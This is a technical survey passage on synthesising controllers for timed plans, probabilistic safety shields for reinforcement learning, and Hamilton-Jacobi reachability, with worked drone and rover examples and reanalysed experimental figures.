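Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta state two theorems. The first is that a controller derived from a winning strategy correctly executes the plan, reaches its goals and maintains dynamic controllability throughout. The second is that if UPPAAL-TIGA has optimised the strategy to minimise the plan's duration within its time horizon from 0 to H, both the strategy and the controller derived from it are time-optimal.

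The first theorem depends on two earlier results by Cesta and colleagues. They only sketch a proof that the automata reproduce all the plan's behaviours and no others. Their argument that the strategy never uses information about the future is short and relies on the fact that UPPAAL-TIGA searches forward. Both theorems concern one given plan. If that plan has no winning strategy, a different plan for the same mission may still have one.

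Turning a strategy into a working controller can cause problems. *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games* (2025) criticises an earlier construction for inheriting flaws from UPPAAL's definition of a strategy. The paper builds the controller as a separate automaton that runs alongside the system and shares its action labels. This automaton is not allowed to reset the system's clocks or restrict the environment's moves.

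### What a strategy adds to a flexible plan

An agent can also execute a flexible plan without solving a game. It stores the time limits as a network of constraints and updates the network after each event. Abdeddaïm and colleagues compared UPPAAL-TIGA with IxTeT, a planner that works this way, and found that each had advantages over the other.

In one example from Abdeddaïm and colleagues, a photographer waits for a film star who will leave a hotel at some time between 5 and 10 p.m. The photographer can send the picture to a newspaper before 8 or to a television channel after 11, and the employer wants it as soon as possible. Under UPPAAL-TIGA's strategy, the photographer sends the picture at once if the star appears before 8 and otherwise waits until 11. IxTeT's constraints can't express a choice between "before 8" and "after 11" that depends on when the star appears. When the researchers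 dropped the requirement to send the picture as soon as possible, IxTeT found a plan, but under it the photographer always waits until after 11. IxTeT's plans for a rover could also include needless waiting when a drive ended early, while UPPAAL-TIGA's strategies did not.

Executing a strategy also takes less computation, because the agent only has to identify its current state and look up the action. The agent must update a constraint network after each event, but the network still contains open choices that a repair procedure can use when something unexpected happens.

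UPPAAL-TIGA's strategies were less permissive in that they always took the same one of two independent photographs first, while IxTeT left the order open. This is because UPPAAL-TIGA stops at the first strategy that works, as directed search does. When it had to plan the mission itself, it also sometimes filled waiting time with pointless actions, such as moving the cameras down and up again. Adding costs to the model can prevent this, but with costs the tool ran out of memory at eight photographs.

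### The rover experiments

Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta tested their method on the rover with 1 to 5 requested pictures, 1 to 4 communication windows, and a tolerance of 0, 10 or 20 seconds on the end time of each drive, camera movement, picture and transmission. The plans covered 150 seconds for one picture and 550 seconds for five. *Generating Controllers for Flexible Plan Execution*, a workshop paper by Orlandini, Finzi and colleagues on the same experiment, gives the full computing times. The numbers below come from these two openly available papers, not from the 2013 conference paper by Orlandini and colleagues on controller synthesis for safety-critical planning, which has its own evaluation on a real-world control system.

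The planner ran out of memory on 3 of the 60 combinations. On the others, problems that were easy to plan often led to slow synthesis. These are the times in seconds on a laptop, with a tolerance of 0:

| Pictures | Planning, 1 window | Synthesis, 1 window | Planning, 4 windows | Synthesis, 4 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.09 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 57 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
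| 4 | 3.0 | 202 | 193 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 835 | 54 | 62 |

With four pictures, increasing the number of windows from one to four made planning about 65 times slower and synthesis more than 300 times faster. Orlandini and colleagues attribute this to how tightly the planner constrains the plan. An easy problem imposes few constraints, so the planner can leave wide intervals, and UPPAAL-TIGA then has many possible timings to examine. A hard problem forces the planner to fix most of the timing itself, which leaves UPPAAL-TIGA a smaller game to solve.

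The size of the model can't explain the difference, because the automata for five pictures had 69 states with one window and 75 with four. But the resulting strategies had 5,944 rules for one window and 1,191 for four. In the slow cases, synthesis took longer at higher tolerances, as expected. With three pictures and one window, it took 57 seconds at a tolerance of 0 and 186 seconds at 20. Orlandini and colleagues did not measure how tightly each plan was constrained, and they used only one planner, so another planner might show a different pattern.

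The earlier experiments by Cesta and colleagues also suggest that a plan's size is a poor predictor of how long it takes to check. Their plans for a spacecraft in orbit covered up to 10 days and produced about 600 automaton states, yet each check took less than 9 seconds, even when the spacecraft controlled none of the end times of its instruments' tasks. Checking the five-picture rover plan with one window took 167 to 373 seconds on a different computer. The spacecraft's tasks lasted about two minutes with a tolerance of at most 10 seconds, so their relative uncertainty was much smaller than in the rover plan.

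Orlandini and colleagues conclude that synthesis is fast enough for a planner that looks only a short way ahead. The figures for one or two pictures support this, but the results don't support using synthesis for long, loosely constrained plans, because with five pictures and one window it took 835 seconds for a plan that lasts at most 550 seconds.

### Is a time-optimal controller worth computing?

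An ordinary winning strategy only has to reach the goal within the plan's limits, so it has no reason to hurry. Orlandini and colleagues compared ordinary controllers with time-optimal ones by simulating 20 executions of each. They call the gain "negligible", particularly given the extra synthesis time, and recommend the ordinary controllers. Their figures for a tolerance of 0 allow a direct check, again in seconds:

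| Windows | Pictures | Ordinary controller | Time-optimal controller | Time saved | Extra synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 98 | 41 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 243 | 173 | 70 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 242 | 237 | 5 | 81 |
| 1 | 4 | 431 | 428 | 3 | 194 |
| 1 | 5 | 535 | 512 | 23 | 686 |
| 4 | 1 | 116 | 66 | 50 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 2 | 157 | 142 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 230 | 223 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 409 | 404 | 5 | 0.6 |
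| 4 | 5 | 529 | 511 | 18 | 65 |

The verdict against optimisation is right for three or more pictures with one window. For five pictures, more than 11 extra minutes of computation would let the rover finish 4% sooner. The verdict is wrong for one picture, where a fifth of a second of computation shortens the execution by 29%. Optimisation saves more time than it takes in six of the ten cases, including every case with one or two pictures. Orlandini and colleagues recommend their method for these short plans.

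However, these ten cases have no uncertainty about durations, so they measure only how much slack the ordinary controller wastes. With a tolerance of 20 seconds and one window, the saving for one picture falls to 16 seconds, and synthesis still takes about 0.2 seconds longer. For two pictures, synthesis takes 14 seconds longer and execution 14 seconds less, which saves no time overall unless the controller is computed before the mission.

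The largest time saving at that tolerance probably comes from a misprint. For four pictures and one window, the papers report an average of 542 seconds for the ordinary controller and 432 for the optimal one. But the plan's horizon is 450 seconds, so 542 can't be right, and the same figure is given for five pictures. In another case the optimal controller was on average one second slower than the ordinary one. This need not contradict the second theorem, because in a game against the environment, time-optimal normally means the shortest duration the controller can guarantee, whereas the simulations averaged results over randomly drawn durations.

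The simulations also ran inside UPPAAL-TIGA, on the same model it had used to compute the controllers. They therefore measure how quickly a controller finishes, but don't test whether a real drive could take longer than the model allows.

### When the environment can change the sequence

A flexible plan fixes the sequence on each timeline but leaves the timing open. It can therefore handle a slow transmission, but not a picture that may turn out blurred and need retaking, because the sequence would then depend on the result.

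Abdeddaïm and colleagues illustrate such a choice with a robot guide in a museum. The robot presents one picture for 15 to 20 minutes. The visitors then take up to 3 minutes to choose between a second picture, which takes 7 to 10 minutes, and a third, which takes 5 or 6. The visit must last between 20 and 25 minutes. If the robot can set the length of its talks within these ranges, it can always succeed by keeping each talk as short as allowed, because the visit then takes between 15 + 0 + 5 = 20 and 15 + 3 + 7 = 25 minutes. IxTeT can't represent this problem because its tasks can't have alternative outcomes, but a timed game automaton can, with two environment moves leaving the same location. The obstacle is therefore the fixed sequence in a flexible plan, which timed games don't impose.

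*A game-theoretic approach to timeline-based planning with uncertainty* (Gigante and Montanari, 2018) removed this restriction by turning the planning problem into a game. In a timeline-based game, the controller and the environment build the timelines together, and each chooses the values of the state variables it owns. The player that chooses a value does not necessarily control when it ends. For example, the controller may start a drive whose end the environment decides, or the environment may cause a fault whose repair time the controller can influence.

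The game has two sets of synchronisation rules. Domain rules describe what the environment can do, and system rules describe what the controller must achieve. The controller wins if it satisfies the system rules whenever the environment follows the domain rules. Gigante and Montanari proved that winning strategies in these games are strictly more general than control strategies for dynamically controllable flexible plans.

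This generality makes the computation much harder. Gigante and Montanari showed that a doubly exponential amount of memory is enough to decide whether a winning strategy exists. Acampora and colleagues cite a later proof that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so even the best algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for synthesis from full linear temporal logic. The controller in a timeline-based game has to decide both what to do and when to do it, whereas a controller for a flexible plan only decides when to act because the planner has already chosen the actions.

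The complexity proof did not provide a practical way to build a controller, because it relied on procedures that guess the right choice. Acampora and colleagues replaced it with a direct construction. They build an automaton that reads the starts and ends of values and keeps track of which rules still need something to happen. For each rule, it stores limits on the time between events. Take the rule that a transmission ends 10 to 20 seconds after it starts:

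end − start ≤ 20 and start − end ≤ −10

After 6 seconds of transmission, the stored limits change to 14 and −4, so the transmission must last between 4 and 14 more seconds. If the automaton kept such records for every past event, it would grow without end. Acampora and colleagues therefore add up all the finite upper limits in the rules. For events further in the past than this total, only their order can still matter, so the automaton stores a summary of them instead of exact times.

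The automaton is deterministic, so it can be used directly as the basis for a game. An earlier automaton of the same doubly exponential size was nondeterministic, and making it deterministic would have made it exponentially larger. Acampora and colleagues then split each event into separate moves for the controller and the environment, and compute the winning region by working backwards from the goal states. The controller is a finite machine that stays in that region and outputs one move in each state.

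Acampora and colleagues had not implemented the construction when they published it. They expect an implementation would need to represent large sets of states in compressed form, since listing the states would take too long. They also suggest restricting rules to refer only to events before the one that triggers them. A similar restriction in temporal logic lowers the complexity of some synthesis problems from doubly to singly exponential, but nobody had yet proved the same for timeline-based games.

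## What can a controller guarantee when actions have random outcomes?

A designer who knows how likely each outcome is can accept a small probability of loss and give the planner more freedom in return, instead of guarding against everything the environment might do. Suppose the drone meets a headwind on each flight with probability 0.1, independently of other flights, and calm air otherwise.

### Measuring risk

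A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. It has a finite set of states, some of which are bad, a starting state s₀, a finite set of actions, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Any guarantee computed from an MDP depends on these probabilities being right, and researchers are still studying how to learn them, for instance in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

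Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, treat a planner as a rule that gives each available action a probability, based on everything that has happened so far. V_min(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any planner can achieve from state s, and V_max(s) is the highest. In a bad state V_min is 1. In every other state it is the risk of the least risky action:

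r(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′), summed over all s′

V_min(s) = the smallest r(s, a) among the available actions a

The risk r(s, a) is therefore the probability of a loss if the agent takes action a now and the safest actions ever after. For the drone, take a mission of one trip that starts with a full battery and ends when the drone is back at base or lost. The values at the site are:

| Charge at the site | Risk of flying back | Risk of taking a photo | V_min |
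|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V_max is 1 in all these states, because a planner can keep taking photos until the battery is empty.

The equations for V_min can have several solutions, of which the smallest is correct. For a harmless state in which the agent can only wait, they reduce to V = V, which any number satisfies, but the correct value is 0. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* how this affects value iteration, the usual method of computing V_min. Value iteration starts with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly. The values approach the true risk from below, so a program that stops early underestimates it. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, which newer variants of value iteration provide.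 Pranger and Könighofer's software uses such methods by default.

The safety threshold, ν, is the largest accepted probability of reaching a bad state from s₀. It applies to the whole run, not to each action. A planner is safe if it stays within the threshold without help. At ν = 0.09, a planner that loses the drone on 9% of trips counts as safe. Real operators would choose a much lower threshold, but 0.09 keeps the arithmetic simple.

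### Limiting the risk of each action

A classical shield, which is based on a safety game, can block nearly every action when all useful actions carry some risk. Suppose the drone's motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each flight. The safety game treats this failure as a possible move by the environment, so flying is never safe and the most permissive controller keeps the drone at base. If waiting could also end in a loss, no controller could win the game. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to such cases by allowing only actions whose risk equals the minimum, V_min(s). This rule also keeps the drone at base, because waiting is less risky than flying.

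Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield has a parameter δ between 0 and 1 and allows action a in state s if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, even where every action is dangerous. But where a risk-free action exists, V_min is 0 and the shield blocks every risky action at any δ above 0. With 2 units left at the site, for example, it would forbid the photo. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive variant, which limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio.

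Neither variant limits the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues show this with a three-step process. At each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, the only action also fails with probability 0.1. The lowest possible risk is therefore 0.1 and the highest is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Taking the risky action at just one of the first two steps gives a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This is less than twice the minimum, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action at either step. It also allows a planner to take it at both, and the resulting risk of 0.271 would exceed a safety threshold of 0.2 that taking it once would meet.

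Jansen and colleagues compute an action's risk by assuming that the safest actions follow it. They acknowledge that a planner that keeps making bad choices can therefore violate the requirement with high probability. They considered assuming the worst later choices instead, but a shield built that way may be too restrictive and may leave the agent in a state with no allowed action.

A fixed limit on the risk of each action has the same weakness. Pranger and Könighofer's shields allow an action if its risk is below a set limit, and fall back on the least risky actions if none qualifies. With a limit of 0.1 per action, such a shield would let the drone take a photo on every trip with 2 units left. Over ten trips, the probability of losing the drone would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the limit. This is true for each action separately,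 if the safest actions follow it.

These simpler shields can still prevent many losses. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, where it had a fixed 0.1 probability of slipping north or south. With shield limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent fell into the lava only a few times during training. An agent without a shield learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in.

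Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations and computed risks only for the next ten steps. Over 300 training games on a small maze with one ghost, the agent with the shield won 84% of games, compared with 4% for the agent without it. With two ghosts on a larger maze, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 40%, and with three ghosts from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts on the largest maze, neither agent won a game, although computing the shield had taken five and a half hours. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the player from being surrounded.

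### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The most permissive controller for a safety game makes every planner safe and never interferes with a planner that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every accepted level of risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield has both properties.

The drone shows why. On a full battery, it can safely take two photos after a calm outward flight and one after a headwind. In both cases a further photo leaves it with 1 unit, and it is then lost if the flight home meets a headwind. Call this further photo the extra photo. At a threshold of 0.09, consider three planners:

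| Planner takes the extra photo | Probability of losing the drone | Safe at 0.09? |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a calm flight out | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Yes |
| Only after a headwind | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Yes |
| Always | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | No |

A shield that makes every planner safe must change what the last planner does on at least one of the two branches. Suppose it blocks the extra photo after a calm flight. It must then also block the safe planner that takes the extra photo only after a calm flight, because both planners have behaved identically so far and the shield has no information about what either would have done after a headwind. If it instead blocks the extra photo after a headwind, it interferes with the safe planner that takes it only then. Interfering earlier, for instance by preventing take-off, would affect both safe planners. So no shield can make every planner safe without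 interfering with at least one planner that was already safe.

The same argument covers every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 if planners may choose at random. A planner can vary how often it drains the battery to cause any loss probability up to 0.9 through the calm branch and up to 0.1 through the headwind branch. For every such threshold, there are two probabilities, one from each branch, that are each within the threshold but add up to more than it.

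The pooling argument for safety games fails here because, with a threshold above 0, the branches share one allowance, and a controller can observe only the branch that occurs. In a safety game, each state is winning or losing regardless of what happens elsewhere. Here, a controller that allows the extra photo only after a calm flight is safe, and so is one that allows it only after a headwind, but one that allows it in both cases is not.

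### What a shield can guarantee instead

A shield has to make some assumption about the branches it can't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the planner would have taken the safest actions there, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous ones.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called incurred risk. Write hₖ for the history up to step k, sₖ for the state at that step, and dₖ for the probabilities with which the planner chooses its next action. The average risk of that choice is r(sₖ, dₖ). Then

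incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (r(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ)), summed over all steps so far

Each term measures how much riskier the choice was than the safest one, weighted by the probability of reaching that point. The shield allows a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most ν − V_min(s₀). Otherwise it restricts the planner to the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield starts from the other end. Incurred safety measures how much safer the planner's choices have been than the most dangerous ones:

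incurred safety = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (V_max(sₖ) − R(sₖ, dₖ))

R is computed like r, but with V_max in place of V_min. The shield allows only the safest actions until the total reaches V_max(s₀) − ν. After that, even the worst behaviour on the other branches could not raise the risk above the threshold.

In the three-step process, suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the planner tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe and the risky action at the first step. This choice incurs a risk of 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045. The optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it allows the choice. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss provides only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it and the agent takes the safe action. That action provides 0.081, which is enough for the shield to allow the risky action at the second step. The total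 risk is then 0.19.

In the drone example, the optimistic shield permits the extra photo both after a calm flight, where it adds 0.09 to the probability of losing the drone, and after a headwind, where it adds 0.01. A planner that always takes the photo therefore loses the drone with probability 0.10, which is above the threshold. The pessimistic shield never permits the photo. After a calm flight, it counts the drone as lost on the headwind branch, whose probability of 0.1 already exceeds the threshold. After a headwind, it counts the drone as lost on the calm branch.

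Saturated shields lie between these extremes. A shield is saturated if it makes every planner safe and could not allow any further planner without losing this property. One saturated shield for the drone uses the whole 0.09 by allowing the extra photo after a calm flight but never after a headwind. Another always allows it after a headwind, which uses 0.01, and after a calm flight lets the planner take it with a probability of at most 8/9, which uses the other 0.08. Neither is more permissive than the other, since each allows planners that the other blocks. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one, so the designer has to decide where the risk is worth taking.

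| Shield | Safety guarantee | Limit on interference |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Every planner becomes as safe as possible | Leaves all safe planners alone only if the threshold is 0 |
| δ-shield | None for the whole run | None |
| Optimistic | The choices on the observed branch could belong to a safe planner | Never changes a safe planner |
| Pessimistic | Every planner becomes safe | Intervenes only if the choices so far could belong to an unsafe planner |
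| Saturated | Every planner becomes safe | Could not allow another planner and stay safe |

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. If no state can recur, there are finitely many histories, and linear programming can find a saturated shield. They also prove that every saturated shield allows every planner that the pessimistic shield allows and none that the optimistic shield blocks.

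### Building a shield from experience

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step, using records of what a planner has tried to do. Each record consists of a history and the choice that the planner proposed at that point. The offline construction works through a finished log:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next record and provisionally allow its choice, together with the earlier choices that lead to it.
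3. Compute the highest probability of a loss that any planner could cause under this enlarged shield, assuming the safest actions wherever the shield has no record.
4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν, and discard it otherwise.

Every shield produced along the way is safe because the third step checks all branches together. For each record in the log, the final shield's decision matches that of some saturated shield.

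The order of the records affects which choices the shield accepts. If the drone's log begins with the extra photo after a calm flight, the worst case is 0.09 and the shield accepts it. Adding the extra photo after a headwind would raise the worst case to 0.10, so the shield rejects it. In the opposite order, the shield accepts the extra photo after a headwind and then rejects the one after a calm flight. This uses only 0.01 of its allowance, and the drone can take the accepted photo on one trip in ten. The shield can use more of the allowance only if the log also contains less risky choices, such as taking the extra photo half the time. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early records with another shield so that accepting less useful choices doesn't prevent the shield from accepting better ones.

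The online construction needs no log. In the first episode (a trip, for the drone), the shield allows only the safest actions and records what the planner proposes. Between episodes, it applies the four-step procedure to these records. So the shield blocks a risky choice the first time the planner proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield at every step, rather than at the end of the episode, would break the guarantee. Suppose the drone flies out in calm air and the planner proposes the extra photo. An immediate update would give a worst case of 0.09 and allow the photo. In a headwind, it would give a worst case of 0.01 and also allow the photo. The drone would therefore take the extra photo in either case, and the probability of losing the drone, calculated before take-off, would be 0.10. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but which one is used depends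 on the wind. When updates happen only between trips, the shield is fixed before the next wind is known, so its worst-case calculation covers both branches.

A shield that uses the full history can't apply what it records about one history to another. Heck and colleagues therefore also built memoryless shields, which use only the current state, so each record applies to every history that ends in that state. These shields resemble earlier permissive controllers, which are chosen by an overall score, and choosing them this way is NP-hard. Ignoring history can make a shield more restrictive. For example, the drone with 2 units at the site is in the same state whether it has taken two photos after a calm flight or one after a headwind. A memoryless shield has to apply the same rule to both, so at a threshold of 0.09 it can't let a planner always take the extra photo after either flight.

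### Asking the planner to declare its risks

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that must work with any planner and learn only what it does on the branch that occurs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues change what the planner has to supply. In their method, the agent carries an allowance q, the highest probability of a loss that it may still cause. It starts with the safety threshold. Whenever the planner chooses an action, it must also declare a new allowance q(s′) for each possible next state s′, subject to

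Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q

No declared allowance may be lower than an upper bound on V_min(s′), since the agent could not keep such a promise.

The drone takes off with an allowance of 0.09. Its planner can declare 0.1 for a calm flight and 0 for a headwind, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09. The drone may then take the extra photo only after a calm flight. If the planner declares 0.1 for a headwind instead, at most 0.08 / 0.9 ≈ 0.089 remains for a calm flight, which is too little for the extra photo. Because the planner divides the risk before the wind is known, the controller can enforce the division in either case.

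Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any planner that bases its choices on the current state and allowance stays within the threshold during and after training. They also show that the best such planner comes close to the best safe planner for the original problem, and gets closer as the bound on V_min becomes more accurate. But the planner has to learn to set allowances as well as choose actions, so this method is better suited to an agent that hasn't been trained yet than to a finished planner that needs a controller added.

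### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four simulated problems: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, and a small and a large grid on which a drone makes deliveries. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. On each problem, the researchers tested a greedy planner that ignored safety, a timid planner trained to prefer safe choices, and a planner that chose at random. They tested each planner with three thresholds, for a total of 36 cases.

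The results for the greedy planner at a threshold of 0.2 are typical of the trade-offs. Each cell gives the share of the planner's choices that the shield blocked, followed by the probability of reaching a bad state:

| Problem | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0%, 0.125 | 98.0%, 0 | 26.5%, 0.125 | 6.4%, 0.125 | 3.2%, 0.125 | 26.5%, 0.125 |
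| Battery | 0%, 0.479 | 22.9%, 0 | 0%, 0.479 | 13.0%, 0.062 | 9.2%, 0.097 | 7.6%, 0.155 |
| Small grid | 0%, 0.240 | 79.3%, 0 | 0%, 0.240 | 46.2%, 0.160 | 34.4%, 0.200 | 76.1%, 0.054 |
| Large grid | 0%, 0.912 | 84.0%, 0 | 8.5%, 0.139 | 26.7%, 0.197 | 25.7%, 0.200 | 84.0%, 0 |

In the corridor, the greedy planner was already safe at this threshold, yet the classical shield blocked nearly all its choices. The offline shield blocked about 3% of them, a small example of the interference that the theorem shows is unavoidable in general. On the large grid, the δ-shield blocked far less than the online and offline shields and still stayed within the threshold. But on the small grid and the battery problem, it blocked nothing and the planner exceeded the threshold. The additive δ-shield violated the threshold in 12 of the 36 cases.

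The optimistic shield did so in at least 18. Its worst result came from the random planner on the large grid, which reached a bad state with probability 0.785 at a threshold of 0.01. The definition of incurred risk may explain this, because a random planner spreads its behaviour over a huge number of histories, each so improbable that its risk adds very little to the total. The pessimistic shield was always safe but blocked almost exactly as much as the classical one.

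The shields built from records depend on the planner repeating itself. With the random planner on the small grid, the offline shield allowed 72% of choices at every threshold, no more than the classical shield. The memoryless shield allowed 81% at a threshold of 0.2, because it needs to match only the state. It also did better on the battery problem, where it allowed all of the timid planner's choices at that threshold.

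The offline shields had an advantage in these tests because Heck and colleagues built each one from a million logged steps of the agent it was then used on. A planner that changes during training would match the log less well. The online shields had no such data in advance and were usually only slightly more restrictive. In most cases, the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps, though not for the greedy planner on the small grid. The share of blocked choices is an indirect measure of usefulness, because one blocked choice can matter more to the task than many others. Heck and colleagues did not report how much reward the shielded planners earned.

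Computing V_min took less than a second on every problem. With the greedy planner, the classical shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 choices per second, simulation time included, and the online shield handled between 700 and 1,800. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer because it stores longer histories. On the small grid, it handled 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes. The shields built from records used up to about 430 megabytes of additional memory, compared with less than 15 for the others.

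## How are planned movements kept safe in continuous space?

The models in the previous sections jump between separate states, but a vehicle's position and speed change continuously, and a moving vehicle can't stop at once. A path that touches no obstacle on the map can still end in a crash. Suppose the invented drone flies at 4 m/s towards a wall and can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 16/4 = 4 metres to stop. A planner that ignores momentum might plan for it to start braking 3 metres from the wall. The path to that point is clear, but the drone would hit the wall at 2 m/s.

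At 10 metres from the wall, the drone can stop in time from any speed up to about 6.3 m/s, but above that speed a crash is unavoidable.

### The largest set in which a vehicle can stay

A set of states is controlled invariant if some controller can keep the system in the set forever from any state in it, whatever the environment does. The aim is to find the largest such set that contains only safe states, which corresponds to the winning region of a safety game. For the drone flying toward the wall at speed v from distance d, this set consists of the states with d ≥ v²/4.

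The aircraft example in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* by Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000) shows that the set of states a controller can keep safe can be smaller than the stated limits suggest. Their model of a DC-8 airliner must keep its airspeed and angle of climb between fixed limits, which form a rectangle. In two corners, the aircraft is within its limits but can't stay within them. If it flies near its lowest speed and climbs near its steepest angle, it slows down even at full thrust. In the opposite corner, near its highest speed and steepest descent, it speeds up even at minimum thrust. The controller has to keep the aircraft out of both corners, even though the stated limits allow them.

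Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the largest controlled invariant set. Let l(x) be a function of the state x that is negative inside the unsafe set, and let the system move according to dx/dt = f(x, u, w), where the controller chooses u and the environment chooses w. The computation starts with J(x, 0) = l(x) and works backwards in time:

−∂J/∂t = H, where H = max over u of (min over w of ∂J/∂x · f(x, u, w))

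H is the fastest rate at which the controller can make J rise against the environment's worst-case response. The controller chooses first and the environment responds, the same cautious order as in the drone's battery game. Where J is zero or negative, Tomlin and colleagues replace H with the smaller of H and 0, so that a state found to be unsafe stays unsafe. Otherwise, the method would classify a flight through the wall as safe if it came out on the other side.

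After the computation has gone back t seconds, J is negative exactly where the environment can force the system into the unsafe set within t seconds. If J converges, the states where its limit is non-negative form the largest controlled invariant set. This method is the continuous version of the backward computation that solves a safety game, and it also yields a most permissive controller. The controller allows every command inside the set, but only commands that keep J from falling on the boundary. The drone may therefore use any command until d = v²/4, when it must brake fully.

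Tomlin and colleagues also analyse a case with a hostile environment, in which one platoon of automated cars follows another. The rear platoon can brake at 5 m/s² and the front one at 6 m/s². In an emergency, cars within a platoon may bump into each other, which can speed up the leader of the rear platoon and slow the last car of the front one by up to 3 m/s each. In the worst case, both bumps happen at once and the front platoon then brakes as hard as it can. The rear platoon's best response is to brake fully too. If both platoons were travelling at 30 m/s before the bumps, the rear leader would need 33²/10 ≈ 109 metres to stop and the last car in front 27²/12 ≈ 61 metres, so the gap would have to be at least 48 metres, compared with 15 metres without the bumps.

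The same paper also describes a modeling error that made the computation give a wrong result. When the researchers included the autopilot's choice of flight mode, the algorithm returned the whole rectangle of speeds and climb angles as safe. Their model let the autopilot switch modes infinitely often in zero time, so the aircraft could stay in a corner of the rectangle because no time passed. Requiring a minimum time in each mode removed the error.

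Designers can also use an invariant set to check the commands of an unverified planner. Zhong (2023), in *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses one to build a post-shield whose fallback is the controller that keeps the system inside the set. Zhong tested this design mostly in simulation, but also on a real quadrotor.

### Why the computation grows so quickly

For simple systems such as the platoons, J has a formula. For most others, a computer has to store J's value at every point of a grid that covers all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. In 2000, Tomlin and colleagues needed about 75 minutes for one iteration on a grid of about 90,000 points. Computers are faster now, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Exact and Efficient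 Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five variables, and the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) calls direct application intractable in most cases because of this growth.

Chen and Tomlin avoid the growth in grid points for systems that split into parts with separate dynamics. They solve each part on its own, then reconstruct the full solution exactly. Two parts with three variables each would need 2 million grid points instead of a trillion. But a car, for example, doesn't split up this way, because its sideways motion depends on its forward speed and rate of turn.

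### Limiting each command with a barrier function

A controller that acts only at the boundary has to switch abruptly from no braking to full braking. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that such a controller may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. They limit how fast the system may approach the boundary instead. A barrier function h is a function of the state that is non-negative in the safe region and negative outside it. The controller must choose commands that satisfy

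dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. (The general condition allows any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition says that h must not fall. Further inside, h may fall, but at a rate no greater than α times its current value. It therefore stays at or above h(0) · e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

A suitable barrier function for the drone is the distance that would remain if it braked fully from now on:

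h = d − v²/(2a)

At 10 metres and 4 m/s, h = 10 − 4 = 6. This is also a Hamilton-Jacobi value. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) defines a state's cost as the smallest value of l along its trajectory, which here is the smallest distance to the wall.

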